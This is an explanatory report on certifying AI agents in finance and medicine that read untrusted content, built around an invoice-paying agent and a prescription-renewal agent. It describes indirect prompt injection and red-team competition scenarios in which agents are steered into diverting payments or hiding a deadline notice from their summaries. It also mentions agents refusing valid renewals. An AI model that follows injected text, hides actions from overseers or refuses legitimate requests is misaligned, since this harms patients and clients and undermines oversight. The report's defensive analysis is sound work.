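# Certifying AI agents against untrusted content in finance and medicine

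## AI agents, untrusted content and what a certificate would say

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with software tools that, for example, send e-mail, search a database or pay a bill. Agents do much of their work by reading e-mails, web pages and documents, all of which strangers can write. Text planted there can make the agent pay the wrong account or leak a patient's file. Finance and medicine both have established ways of approving software before it does anything consequential. Approval can take the form of certification, a formal statement by someone answerable for it that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. Whether anyone could honestly certify an agent that reads strangers' text depends a good deal on how the certificate is worded.

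### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes that program as a loop: it prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function that the output names), and puts the result into the next prompt. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop as a formula. At step $t$ the agent draws an action

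$$a_t \sim f(\cdot \mid p, Tr_{t-1}, M_t)$$

where $f$ is the model, $p$ is the user's request, $Tr_{t-1}$ is the record of every earlier action and what came back from it, and $M_t$ is memory that lasts from one task to the next, including the developer's standing instructions. The action may be a tool call or a message to the user. The tool runs and returns a result, the program adds both to the record, and the model runs again.

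Everything to the right of the bar is the context, which is the text the model uses to pick an action. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant finds a recipe, checks the pantry and orders what is missing, and the text of a recipe blog ends up in the same record as the user's answers. The tilde means that the model samples its action, so the same context can lead to different actions on different runs.

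### Why text that the agent reads can act as an instruction

A person looking at that context can tell the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's e-mail apart, but the model doesn't receive them as separate parts. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the software joins sources of different trust levels into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model works with), and the same layers of the network process all of them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C (2025) argues that a database engine can keep data and instructions apart, but a model has no such distinction inside it and only predicts the next token. Developers can make attacks harder by marking a stranger's text as data or by training the model to give the developer's words priority, though David C sees both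 as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't have one.

Untrusted content is anything the agent reads that someone other than its operator or authorised user could have written. A harmless e-mail from an unknown sender is therefore untrusted too. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it in as a user, and indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working. Attackers usually inject instructions, but *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats this as one category of a wider class of attacks, in which the model mistakes an attacker's data for some other component of the context.

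*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the underlying problem as a mismatch of authority. Whoever writes a web page is entitled to decide what it contains, but has no say over what somebody else's agent does after reading it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the typical ranking as developer, operator, user and then environment, but finds that most implementations feed results from the environment back into planning as though they were highly trusted.

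An agent may also read an injection and carry on with its job, so a detector that is good at spotting injected text may reveal little about whether the text controls what the agent does. The attack success rate instead measures the share of attack attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal.

### Two agents

This section uses two imaginary examples: a bank's agent that pays invoices received by e-mail, and an agent that renews prescriptions after talking to a patient. The prescription agent closely resembles a real one in Utah.

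| | Invoice agent | Prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | E-mails and attached invoices; the list of approved suppliers and their bank details; purchase orders; notes on earlier payments | The patient's messages and uploaded documents; the earlier prescription; possibly the patient's health record |
| Who could have written it | Anyone who knows the e-mail address; a real supplier; an intruder in a supplier's mailbox; the bank's own staff | The patient; someone posing as the patient; any clinic or laboratory that adds to the record |
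| What it can do | Schedule a payment; reply to the sender; file an e-mail or mark it as read; put forward a change to a supplier's details | Renew a prescription for a limited period; refuse; pass the case to a clinician |

The Utah system belongs to Doctronic, a health technology company, and runs as a pilot under an agreement with the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows it to process renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a licensed provider has already prescribed, but not to issue new prescriptions, handle controlled or addictive substances, or change a treatment plan. What such an agent should read is less settled. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. A fuller record gives the agent better grounds for a decision,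 but it also means the agent will read text written by more people.

The patient doesn't fit neatly into the definitions. A patient is an authorised user who is entitled to ask for a renewal but has no authority to decide that a prescribing rule doesn't apply. A patient who tries to persuade the agent to break its rules is attempting direct injection. If the identity check can fail, even the patient's ordinary messages are untrusted content, since someone else could have sent them. The invoice agent is a simpler case because nearly everything in its mailbox comes from outside.

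In both cases the damage can look like ordinary work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents. Its designers kept each harmful action close to the agent's current task. In one scenario, attackers had to get an assistant that was checking for urgent e-mails to mark a critical deadline notice as read and leave it out of its summary. Similarly, the invoice agent could make a payment with its usual tool but with one account number changed, and the prescription agent could approve a renewal that should have gone to a doctor.

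### Why nobody can list the attacks

Engineers who can't test every input usually sort the inputs into classes and test some from each. This works fairly well for an invoice on a fixed form, with an amount, a date and an account number, but badly for the e-mail around it. A message of 100 words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has $10{,}000^{100}$, or $10^{400}$, possible forms. Nearly all are gibberish, but the meaningful ones still outnumber any conceivable set of tests, and a single request can be phrased in any number of ways. David C objects to filters that block known bad phrases for this reason, since an attacker can always rephrase. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also lists covering the "enormous space of possible natural language attacks" as an open difficulty in evaluation.

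The number of possible inputs would not by itself rule out certification. A program that adds two numbers also has more possible inputs than anyone can try, but a specification gives the right answer for every pair, and an engineer can prove that the code meets it. Nobody has a specification that sorts safe text from unsafe text, and Siu and colleagues give a reason to think that none is possible. Their example is a request to delete a particular file, which is legitimate when an authorised user wants a clean-up but destroys data when the same words come from an unauthorised source. The invoice agent would meet the same difficulty whenever a message announced that a supplier had changed banks. Suppliers do change banks, and an honest notice may differ from a fraudulent one only in the account number, so the agent needs some fact from outside the message to tell them apart.

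Siu and colleagues offer a different kind of specification, which applies to an action in its context. An action is secure if the agent is pursuing an objective that the user authorised, the action serves that objective, the instructions came from an authenticated source, and information moved only where permissions allow. Checking these conditions while the agent runs would require functions, which Siu and colleagues call oracles, that identify which inputs led to the action and where those inputs came from. They accept that perfect oracles may not exist, since someone would have to infer the answers from the workings of a neural network, so there is no reliable way to check whether an action meets the definition.

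### Accidents and attacks

An agent can make mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. To estimate how often, engineers use the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs a system receives in use. If the prescription agent mishandles one request in 10,000 and receives 1,000 a day, it will make a mistake about every ten days. That estimate holds as long as patients keep asking for similar things in similar ways.

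An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from that distribution. Someone who finds a wording that works will send it every time, so the figure of one in 10,000 no longer describes the risk. Even an unreliable attack can succeed if it is repeated. If it works with probability $q$ on each independent try, it works at least once in $k$ tries with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. For $q$ of 1 per cent and 100 tries, this is about 63 per cent.

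Utah's account of its pilot covers both kinds of failure. An outside red team, brought in to attack the system, found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", while the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy concluded that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". These findings are compatible because the second concerns something like the operational profile, and typical users don't include people looking for a way round the guardrails.

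An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defence under test. CAISI wants evaluations to keep changing because real attackers keep looking for new methods and fit them to their targets. Stopping every attack in last year's collection shows only that a defence works against those attacks. NIST asks researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, and observes that new defences often look very powerful until an unforeseen type of attack arrives.

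### Testing, validation, authorisation and certification

Testing means running a system on chosen inputs and recording what happens. Validation is the broader work of gathering evidence that the system does what its intended use requires. That evidence includes test results and, for the prescription agent, could include a doctor's review of past decisions. Authorisation is permission to operate, granted by a body with the legal power to do so, perhaps for a limited time or purpose. Certification adds a claim about the system itself, and a person or body is accountable for that claim.

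Utah explicitly separates permission to run an AI agent from certification of the agent, and has approved a pilot with Doctronic, LLC on that basis. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), to which the state's licensing division is also a party, runs for 12 months. It grants "regulatory mitigation only" and does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Either the Office or the company may end it at any time, for any reason, and harmed patients keep every legal remedy against the company. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that such agreements adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period.

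### Four things a certificate could claim

The strongest claim a certificate could contain is that the agent resists every injection. One successful attack would make it false, and CAISI reports that participants in the competition found at least one against each of the 13 models they faced. NIST also cites a theoretical argument that, so long as a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it. The argument concerns models, and an agent has other software around its model, but it leaves little reason to expect that an agent with no known successful attack will stay that way. David C advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

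A more modest signatory could certify that *the agent fails at no more than a stated rate in a stated test*. Bad measurement would make this false, for example if the scoring missed successful attacks or if the agent tested differed from the agent in use. The signatory would also have to describe the test in detail. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the attacker controlled a fixed portion of one outside source, saw the conversation up to that point, knew the exact harmful action to aim for, and had a single turn to bring it about. Even "attempt" needs a definition, because the 8,648 successes were 3.2 per cent of all attempts but 12.8 per cent of those that participants submitted for judging. If someone invents a new attack the following week, the statement remains true but becomes a worse guide to what will happen in the bank's mailbox, which it never covered.

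A certificate could instead claim that *the agent cannot cause a named harm, whatever it reads*. This claim is about the system around the model. It relies on deterministic controls, which are ordinary program code outside the model that allows or blocks actions by fixed rules. Code might refuse any payment to an account that is not on the approved list, regardless of how an e-mail had influenced the model. David C recommends putting more effort into safeguards like this than into keeping malicious text away from the model, and the Utah Office reports "hard stops" against unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. The claim would be false if the code had a bug, or if the agent could cause the harm through permitted steps, for example by editing the approved list. Siu and colleagues warn that individually safe actions can combine into a violation. The claim can also be true but not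 cover the harm that matters. For example, a rule against paying unapproved accounts does not stop the agent from paying an approved supplier twice. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, say that enforced limits on actions provide strong, verifiable guarantees, and that the main difficulty is anticipating every class of unsafe action.

Finally, someone could certify that *the agent is operated under adequate supervision*, which is a claim about people and procedures. After about three months, the Utah pilot was still in its first phase, in which a licensed practitioner had to authorise every renewal. The draft agreement requires monthly reports that include how often physicians agreed with the system's decisions. The claim is false if reviewers approve actions without properly checking them. Syed and colleagues list approval fatigue and automation bias, the habit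 of deferring to a machine's output, as the characteristic problems of agents with a human in the loop. The claim is also false if careful reviewers can't see what went wrong. Most scenarios in the competition required the attacker to hide the harmful action from the agent's final reply, and Dziemian and colleagues judge the full logs of tool use too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A clerk who carefully read every summary from the invoice agent could therefore still approve a diverted payment. The certificate would also need a standard for "adequate", and an agreement rate measured on ordinary patients would not show how well doctors and the agent perform when a patient tries to deceive them.

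## How medical device regulators accept software that cannot be fully tested

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices containing software that cannot be fully tested, relying on other evidence. In *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), it states that "except for the simplest of programs, software cannot be exhaustively tested". Developers can't try every input or follow every path that data might take through a running program. The FDA also warns against relying heavily on a test that finds no errors, because the test may have been superficial.

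The guidance is not binding, and parts of it are out of date. The FDA has replaced the section on manufacturing software, as the professional society RAPS reported, and new quality rules took effect in February 2026. But the guidance's account of validation still explains how a company can vouch for software it has only partly tested.

### Confidence instead of complete testing

The FDA defines validation as confirming, with objective evidence, that software suits its intended use and can consistently meet its requirements. Because testing can't go on forever, the manufacturer aims for a "level of confidence" in the software. To reach it, the manufacturer inspects the code, reviews the design, estimates how many defects remain, and traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it. The FDA expects more of this work when the software could do more harm.

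Testing depends on written requirements, which should list all the software's inputs and outputs, the values it will accept and what counts as an error. The tester must also set the expected result of each test before running it. For example, a program might calculate a dose from body weight and accept anything from 40 to 150 kilograms. A tester who tries both limits, a few weights between them and a few outside has good reason to trust the program at 71 kilograms, because the same lines of code handle 70, 71 and 72.

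For the prescription agent, the entry under "inputs" would have to be "whatever the patient types", which gives the tester no boundaries to test. A correct answer to one message is also weaker evidence about a similar message than it would be for ordinary software, because no simple rule connects the two. The FDA recommends measuring how much of the program's structure the tests have exercised, and that still works for the ordinary code around a language model. Inside the model, nearly every message passes through the same calculations, so a single test could exercise almost all the code without showing how the model will handle the next message.

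The FDA's recall figures show that this kind of assurance tends to fail when software is changed after release. Of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998, the FDA attributed 242 (7.7 per cent) to software failures, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced by a change made after the software's first release. Recalls don't measure how often software fails, but these figures help explain why the FDA expects a company to revalidate its software after any change, however small. An AI agent may change when its developer edits its standing instructions or when another company updates the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which the agent runs. Under the 2002 guidance, the device manufacturer is already responsible for software it buys from other companies.

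### Working back from the harm

Manufacturers also have to decide which failures matter, and for this they use ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The manufacturer starts from the device's intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. It lists the hazards, works out how each could lead to an injury, and estimates the risk. It then reduces unacceptable risks, preferably by changing the design, otherwise by adding protective measures, and as a last resort by warning or training users. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

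Suppose that the prescription agent counts as a medical device, and that its intended use is to renew existing prescriptions for adults from a fixed list of drugs. Part of its hazard analysis might look like this:

| What goes wrong | Possible harm | Control outside the model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent renews a drug that the patient's doctor has stopped | Side effects from a drug the patient should no longer take | Code compares each request with the current medication record |
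| The agent overlooks a pregnancy | Injury to the foetus from certain blood-pressure drugs | Code sends renewals of those drugs to a clinician if the patient could be pregnant |
| The agent refuses or delays a valid renewal | Seizures after an epilepsy drug runs out | Any request still open after a few hours goes to a clinician |
| The agent approves a drug outside its list | Addiction or overdose | Code rejects every drug that is not on the list |

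The table doesn't include the patient's messages. An engineer can see that the agent might overlook a pregnancy and add a check after the agent without knowing which message would cause the mistake. Hazard analysis therefore needs a list of harms, which is far shorter than a list of inputs, though someone still has to think of every serious harm. The table also includes refusals because refusing whenever a request is in any doubt, the easiest way to make the agent look safe, would leave some patients without medicine they need.

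### Assuming that the software fails

IEC 62304, the international standard for the life cycle of medical device software, sorts software into three safety classes. Software is in class A if its failure can't create an unacceptable risk, class B if its failure could cause a minor injury, and class C if its failure could cause death or serious injury. Manufacturers generally read the standard to mean that, when they choose the class, they must set the probability of a software failure at 1 and may count only safeguards outside the software.

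Software doesn't wear out as hardware does. The FDA points out that software fails without warning, and that a defect in a rarely used branch of a program can go unnoticed until long after release. Years without a failure may mean only that nobody has yet supplied the input that triggers the defect. In its 2002 guidance, the FDA tells manufacturers to evaluate the consequences of a failure and ways to mitigate them, but doesn't set a probability for the failure. In later guidance on software submissions, since replaced, it recommended assuming that the failure would occur.

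Some invented numbers show how this moves the burden to the safeguards. Let $F$ be a failure of the software, $S$ a situation in which that failure reaches a patient, and $H$ an injury that follows. Then

$$P(H) = P(F) \times P(S \mid F) \times P(H \mid S)$$

Suppose the agent wrongly renews a drug that a doctor has stopped. The check against the medication record misses one such error in 50, and one in 20 patients who receive the drug is injured. With $P(F)$ set to 1, the probability of injury is $1 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 0.001$, or one injury for every 1,000 wrong renewals. Using a better model doesn't change that figure, but a check that missed only one error in 500 would divide it by ten.

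A clinician who approves each renewal, as in the first phase of Utah's pilot, also counts as an outside safeguard, at least if the clinician reads each one. If clinicians later reviewed only a sample, the software might move into a stricter class even if its code stayed the same.

The class determines how much engineering work the manufacturer must do. All three classes require a development plan, written requirements and a process for handling problems and changes. Class B adds a documented architecture and tests of the parts as engineers combine them, and class C adds a detailed design for each unit. A foundation model would be hard to fit into this scheme. It resembles what the standard calls software of unknown provenance, which is a component that was not developed for a medical device or that lacks adequate development records. For classes B and C, the manufacturer has to examine any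 published list of the component's known faults, but no supplier could publish a complete list of the texts that misdirect its model.

Some risk will still remain. If the manufacturer can't practicably reduce it further, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer weigh it against the medical benefit, which for the prescription agent would include fewer patients running out of medicine. This requires a fair idea of how much risk is left. The figure of one missed error in 50 would come from ordinary mistakes, but somebody who wanted a particular drug would look for the errors that the check misses.

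### Why attackers get separate treatment

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022 to protect medical devices from attackers. It covers "cyber devices", roughly those that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company seeking FDA authorisation for one must submit a plan for finding and dealing with vulnerabilities after release. It must also provide updates and patches, list the product's software components, and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security.

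The FDA's guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices, reissued in February 2026, explains how to assess the risk of an attack. Manufacturers can't estimate the probability of an attack from past incidents the way they estimate a failure rate from records of broken parts. Instead, they assess exploitability, which is how easily someone could use a weakness. They also draw up a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what route and why. The FDA suggests assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay messages on it. Penetration testers then try to break in, and the manufacturer reports who they were, how independent they were, what they tried and for how long.

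For the prescription agent, this approach would start by identifying everyone who can supply text the agent reads. Just as it assumes a hostile network, it would assume that some of these people will write injections. A company would struggle to rate the exploitability as low, since the attacker needs no special access and can retry with almost no effort. The company would have to show what the agent can't do even after an injection succeeds. This is close to assuming that the software fails, except that the company must consider the failure an attacker would choose, not just a typical one.

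The duty to patch fits prompt injection less well. When a penetration tester finds an ordinary flaw, a programmer can usually correct the faulty lines and test the correction. If, as David C argues, a model has no internal boundary between data and instructions, there are no such lines to correct. The company could retrain the model or filter the wording that worked, but different wording could still succeed. The list of components would include the foundation model's name and version, but a hospital could learn very little from these about what could redirect the model.

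### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

All these methods assume that a company can say what its product is for. In *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisory committee, the FDA questioned whether this would always be true of generative AI. Users of a chatbot that accepts free text may describe a combination of symptoms, test results and circumstances that its developers never encountered. The FDA wrote that without adequate controls, it can become difficult to confirm the limits of a device's intended use, and therefore to decide which requirements apply.

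On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper called *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it starts from the view that testing every conceivable input isn't practical. The FDA is considering whether to assess these devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, by sampling their competence. It stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The paper proposes no change of policy, doesn't tell companies what evidence to submit, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt the approaches it describes.

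#### Two axes of risk

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. The horizontal axis measures what the function does and how independently. It starts with information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score, followed by information that does, such as strong advice to seek emergency care. Functions that act under a clinician's supervision are further along, and fully autonomous ones are at the far end. The vertical axis measures how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on an incorrect output.

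*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA authorisation, gives the FDA paper's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the device only supplies information. An agent that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The prescription agent would sit at or near the autonomous end of the grid, but how high it ranked would depend on the drug, so the same software could need different evidence to renew a blood thinner than to renew a skin cream.

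In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it could realistically lead, because one that begins with general information can end with instructions to the patient. A function may rank higher when patients use it, since they often can't check the output.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in principle but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent way to place a device on them. It also fears that a small difference in placement could bring a large difference in obligations, and it opposes treating a function as riskier just because patients use it. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*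 (2026) that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each region of the grid would need or how the grid relates to the three existing legal classes of medical device.

Neither axis measures who can write what the device reads, which is a more serious gap for agents that read untrusted content. An agent that renews prescriptions using only coded pharmacy records would occupy the same position on the grid as one that renews the same drugs using documents that patients upload, although a stranger could attack the second far more easily.

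#### Ten elements of competence

The FDA would assess the finished device as people will use it, including its instructions, safeguards and interface, not just the foundation model. The first stage is benchmarking, which means running many tests without patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, and the FDA would choose among them based on the device's use and risk. The right-hand column gives a possible test of the prescription agent for each element.

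| Element | What the tests would probe | Possible test of the prescription agent |
|---|---|---|
| S.1 Safety-critical recognition and escalation | How soon the device escalates as a case develops; escalating too little or too much | A patient who wants a routine renewal mentions chest pain |
| S.2 Scope maintenance and boundary adherence | Adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation, drift out of scope; needless refusals | An uploaded document contains an injection aimed at raising the dose |
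| S.3 Calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral | False confidence about contested or outdated information | Two records disagree about the current dose |
| E.1 Clinical knowledge and task fidelity | Guidelines, contraindications, drug interactions, special populations | A patient reports that she is pregnant |
| E.2 Information gathering and analysis | Follow-up questions, settling on an answer too early | A patient forgets to mention a drug bought over the counter |
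| E.3 Quantitative and measurement analysis | Dosing by weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values | A kidney test result arrives in unfamiliar units |
| E.4 Communication and comprehension | Health literacy, empathy, coercive language, automation bias | A patient misreads how often to take the drug |
| R.1 Robustness, reliability and reproducibility | Repeated runs, paraphrases, order of inputs, long conversations | Twenty patients make the same request in different words |
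| R.2 Subgroup performance | Demographic groups, dialects, accents, literacy levels | A patient writes in a regional dialect |
| A.1 Agentic competencies | Planning within safe limits, noticing tool errors, human checkpoints before irreversible actions | The pharmacy system returns an error after the agent sends a renewal |

S.2 includes prompt injection in the medical evaluation and counts needless refusals as failures, so a company can't pass with an agent that refuses everyone. But the law firm WSGR reports that the FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean well-defined, published and reusable tests that measure performance at a particular time. A company can tune its agent to published injections, and an attacker can read them and write different ones. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks have weaknesses, including test data leaking into a model's training, and asks whether qualified third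 parties could keep test sets private. Private test sets would prevent the tuning, but a fixed set of attacks still isn't adaptive.

The human checkpoints in A.1 give more protection if the company uses ordinary code to hold the renewal until a clinician approves it, because a renewal prompted by an injection would still need that approval. If the model decides when to ask a clinician, an injection can make it skip the request.

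The FDA's comparison with doctors also has limits. Medical exams cover only some of the cases a doctor will meet, but they are useful because someone who handles those cases well will usually handle similar ones. R.1 would test whether this holds for a device by rewording the same request. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce would rather drop the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general or human-like ability, and test specific tasks to find out where a system works reliably and where it doesn't. The Chamber's point is even stronger when someone is trying to fool the system. A patient who fools one doctor may not fool the next, but copies of an agent all run the same model, so wording that fools one copy will probably fool the others.

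Security testers and examiners would also interpret the same result differently. If the prescription agent resisted 98 per cent of the injections in an S.2 benchmark, an examiner might call that a high mark, while a penetration tester would report the other 2 per cent as working attacks.

#### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in a real clinic, so the FDA would add a second stage called clinical confirmation. Innolitics describes five forms of it, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure. A company could run the device on past patients' data, run it in "shadow" mode on live cases without using its outputs in care, test it with trained actors playing standardised patients, or ask clinicians to judge how it handles real cases. The most demanding form is a prospective study, possibly a randomised trial, which the FDA wouldn't require for every device.

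Many of the outputs will have no single correct answer. The FDA therefore suggests comparing them with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with the performance of a median clinician. According to WSGR, the FDA also asks whether to compare some devices with the care a patient would otherwise receive, which might be a delayed review or nothing. That comparison could favour the prescription agent if its patients would otherwise go without their drugs.

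Most of this evidence would come from ordinary patients, and thus from the operational profile. Shadow mode in particular would reveal little about attacks, since nobody gains anything from tricking an agent whose renewals no pharmacy will dispense. Standardised patients look more promising, because testers could tell some of the actors to lie about who they are or which medicines they take, and let them change tactics when the agent refuses.

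The FDA also appears open to letting a language model grade the results if it is independent of both the company and the model's developer. A grader that reads the agent's conversations also reads whatever an attacker put into them, so testers would need to attack the grader too.

#### After the comment period

Comments on the discussion paper closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500, and their advice varied widely, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. On 3 November, Reuter (2026) still described a policy on generative AI as something the FDA planned to develop, in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive, a trade publication, that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. That guidance could take a while. According to Covington, the FDA published a discussion paper on AI-enabled devices in 2019, an action plan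 in 2021 and the key guidance years later.

A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would let the FDA evaluate software modifications on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight*. The draft is open for comment until 1 December.

### What an authorisation asserts about untested inputs

The FDA looks for reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness in the riskiest devices and in new kinds of device that resemble nothing already on the market. For safety, federal regulations require valid scientific evidence that the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks for the intended uses and conditions of use, with adequate directions and warnings. A company that uses the more common 510(k) route shows instead that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Innolitics reports that the FDA cleared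 UpDoc, a narrow language-model function under clinicians' supervision, through this route in December 2025. The regulations forbid companies to present a 510(k) clearance as official approval of the device.

Neither finding guarantees a correct output for any particular input. If the FDA found reasonable assurance that the prescription agent was safe, it would be judging that the agent does more good than harm across its intended patients, including those whose messages nobody tested. That judgement relies partly on the untested messages resembling the tested ones, and partly on safeguards outside the agent catching enough errors. An attacker can write a message unlike any that was tested, but can't remove a limit that ordinary code enforces correctly.

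Soon after authorisation, a patient might find wording that gets the device to renew a prescription improperly. The FDA's finding could still be correct, because the FDA never ruled out that possibility. The company would have to assess and address the vulnerability, and the FDA could order a recall if the device were likely to cause serious harm. In the meantime, the patient could obtain only the drugs and quantities that the code allows.

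## How financial regulators accept software that cannot be fully tested

Banks and brokers also run software that nobody can test on every input, such as programs that predict whether a borrower will repay or that trade shares in fractions of a second. US regulators rarely approve a particular program before a firm uses it. The firm decides whether the program is good enough, and examiners may later review how the firm decided and what would stop the program if it went wrong.

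### How a bank vouches for a model

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7 in April 2011. For fifteen years it was the main guide to deciding whether to accept software that cannot be fully tested. It covered models, which are quantitative methods that turn data into estimates, such as a credit score or the likely loss on a portfolio. A model can mislead a bank if it contains an error, or if it is sound but someone uses it for a purpose it doesn't suit.

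Under SR 11-7, validation included a check of the model's conceptual soundness, in which a reviewer examined the theory, data and assumptions behind it. For a model that predicts mortgage defaults, the reviewer might check that the data included a recession and that a higher income lowered the predicted risk. A reviewer could study the program around the invoice agent's language model in the same way. The language model itself is harder to review, because no identifiable part of it contains a rule such as "never take instructions from a supplier".

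Banks also tested models at extreme inputs to find out where they stopped working. If the mortgage model gave sensible estimates until house prices fell by 30 per cent and nonsense beyond that, the bank would know when to stop relying on it. This method works because house prices lie on a scale, unlike the wording of the invoice agent's e-mails.

Outcomes analysis compared a model's estimates with what later happened. Suppose a model gives a daily loss that a trading desk should exceed on only one day in 100. Over 250 trading days, the bank expects 2.5 such days. If the model is right and the days are independent, the number of bad days, $X$, follows a binomial distribution:

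$$P(X \ge 5) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}\, 0.01^{k}\, 0.99^{250-k} \approx 0.11$$

An accurate model will, by chance, have five or more bad days in about one year out of nine, and ten or more in only about 0.03 per cent of years. Under international banking standards, five bad days are therefore a reason for suspicion, and ten are a sign that the model is probably wrong.

That reasoning holds only if bad days occur by chance. Attackers choose when to strike, so a year without bad days would be weak evidence that the invoice agent resists fraud. The bank also needs to know the outcome of each decision, but it may not learn about a diverted payment until the real supplier complains.

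After approving a model, the bank kept monitoring it in case its customers, products or markets changed. It also had to review each model at least once a year, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new guidance. Independent people had to be able to object throughout. In its covering letter to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called this "effective challenge" and said it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer who understands a model but can't get it changed provides little check. The guidance suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews.

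SR 11-7 recommended limits on how a bank used a model, because some risk would remain even after good modelling and careful validation. For example, a bank might let its mortgage model decide applications for up to $500,000 and send larger ones to a loan officer. This is the easiest part of the guidance to apply to the invoice agent, because a limit on payment size works the same way whatever led the agent to request the payment.

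### What replaced SR 11-7

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, called SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. Banks no longer have a fixed timetable for validation. They can concentrate on the models that matter most, judged by each model's purpose and how much business depends on it. Sullivan & Cromwell also note that the guidance is less strict about models from outside suppliers and does not explicitly require a contingency plan for them.

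The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains only that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules and doesn't rest on statistical, economic or financial theory, which would include code that rejects payments to accounts not on an approved list. At the bank with the invoice agent, the guidance would therefore cover neither the agent nor the code that restrains it, although it would cover an ordinary statistical model that scored each payment for fraud.

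Banks still have legal duties when they use agents, even though the model risk guidance, SR 26-2, leaves agents out. Sullivan & Cromwell point out that a bank's general risk management and governance must cover tools outside the guidance. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it. But they can act against violations of law and unsafe or unsound practices, including those that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank's invoice agent paid a fraudster, the bank couldn't use the exclusion as an excuse, though an examiner couldn't cite SR 26-2 to demand a validation report for the agent.

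A bank may also have no way to correct a foundation model built by a supplier. In 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on third parties, including suppliers, to replace their 2023 version. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026), the proposal would let a bank accept some residual risk where reducing it is impractical or the alternatives are limited. The agencies extended the comment period beyond the original deadline of 16 November, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026).

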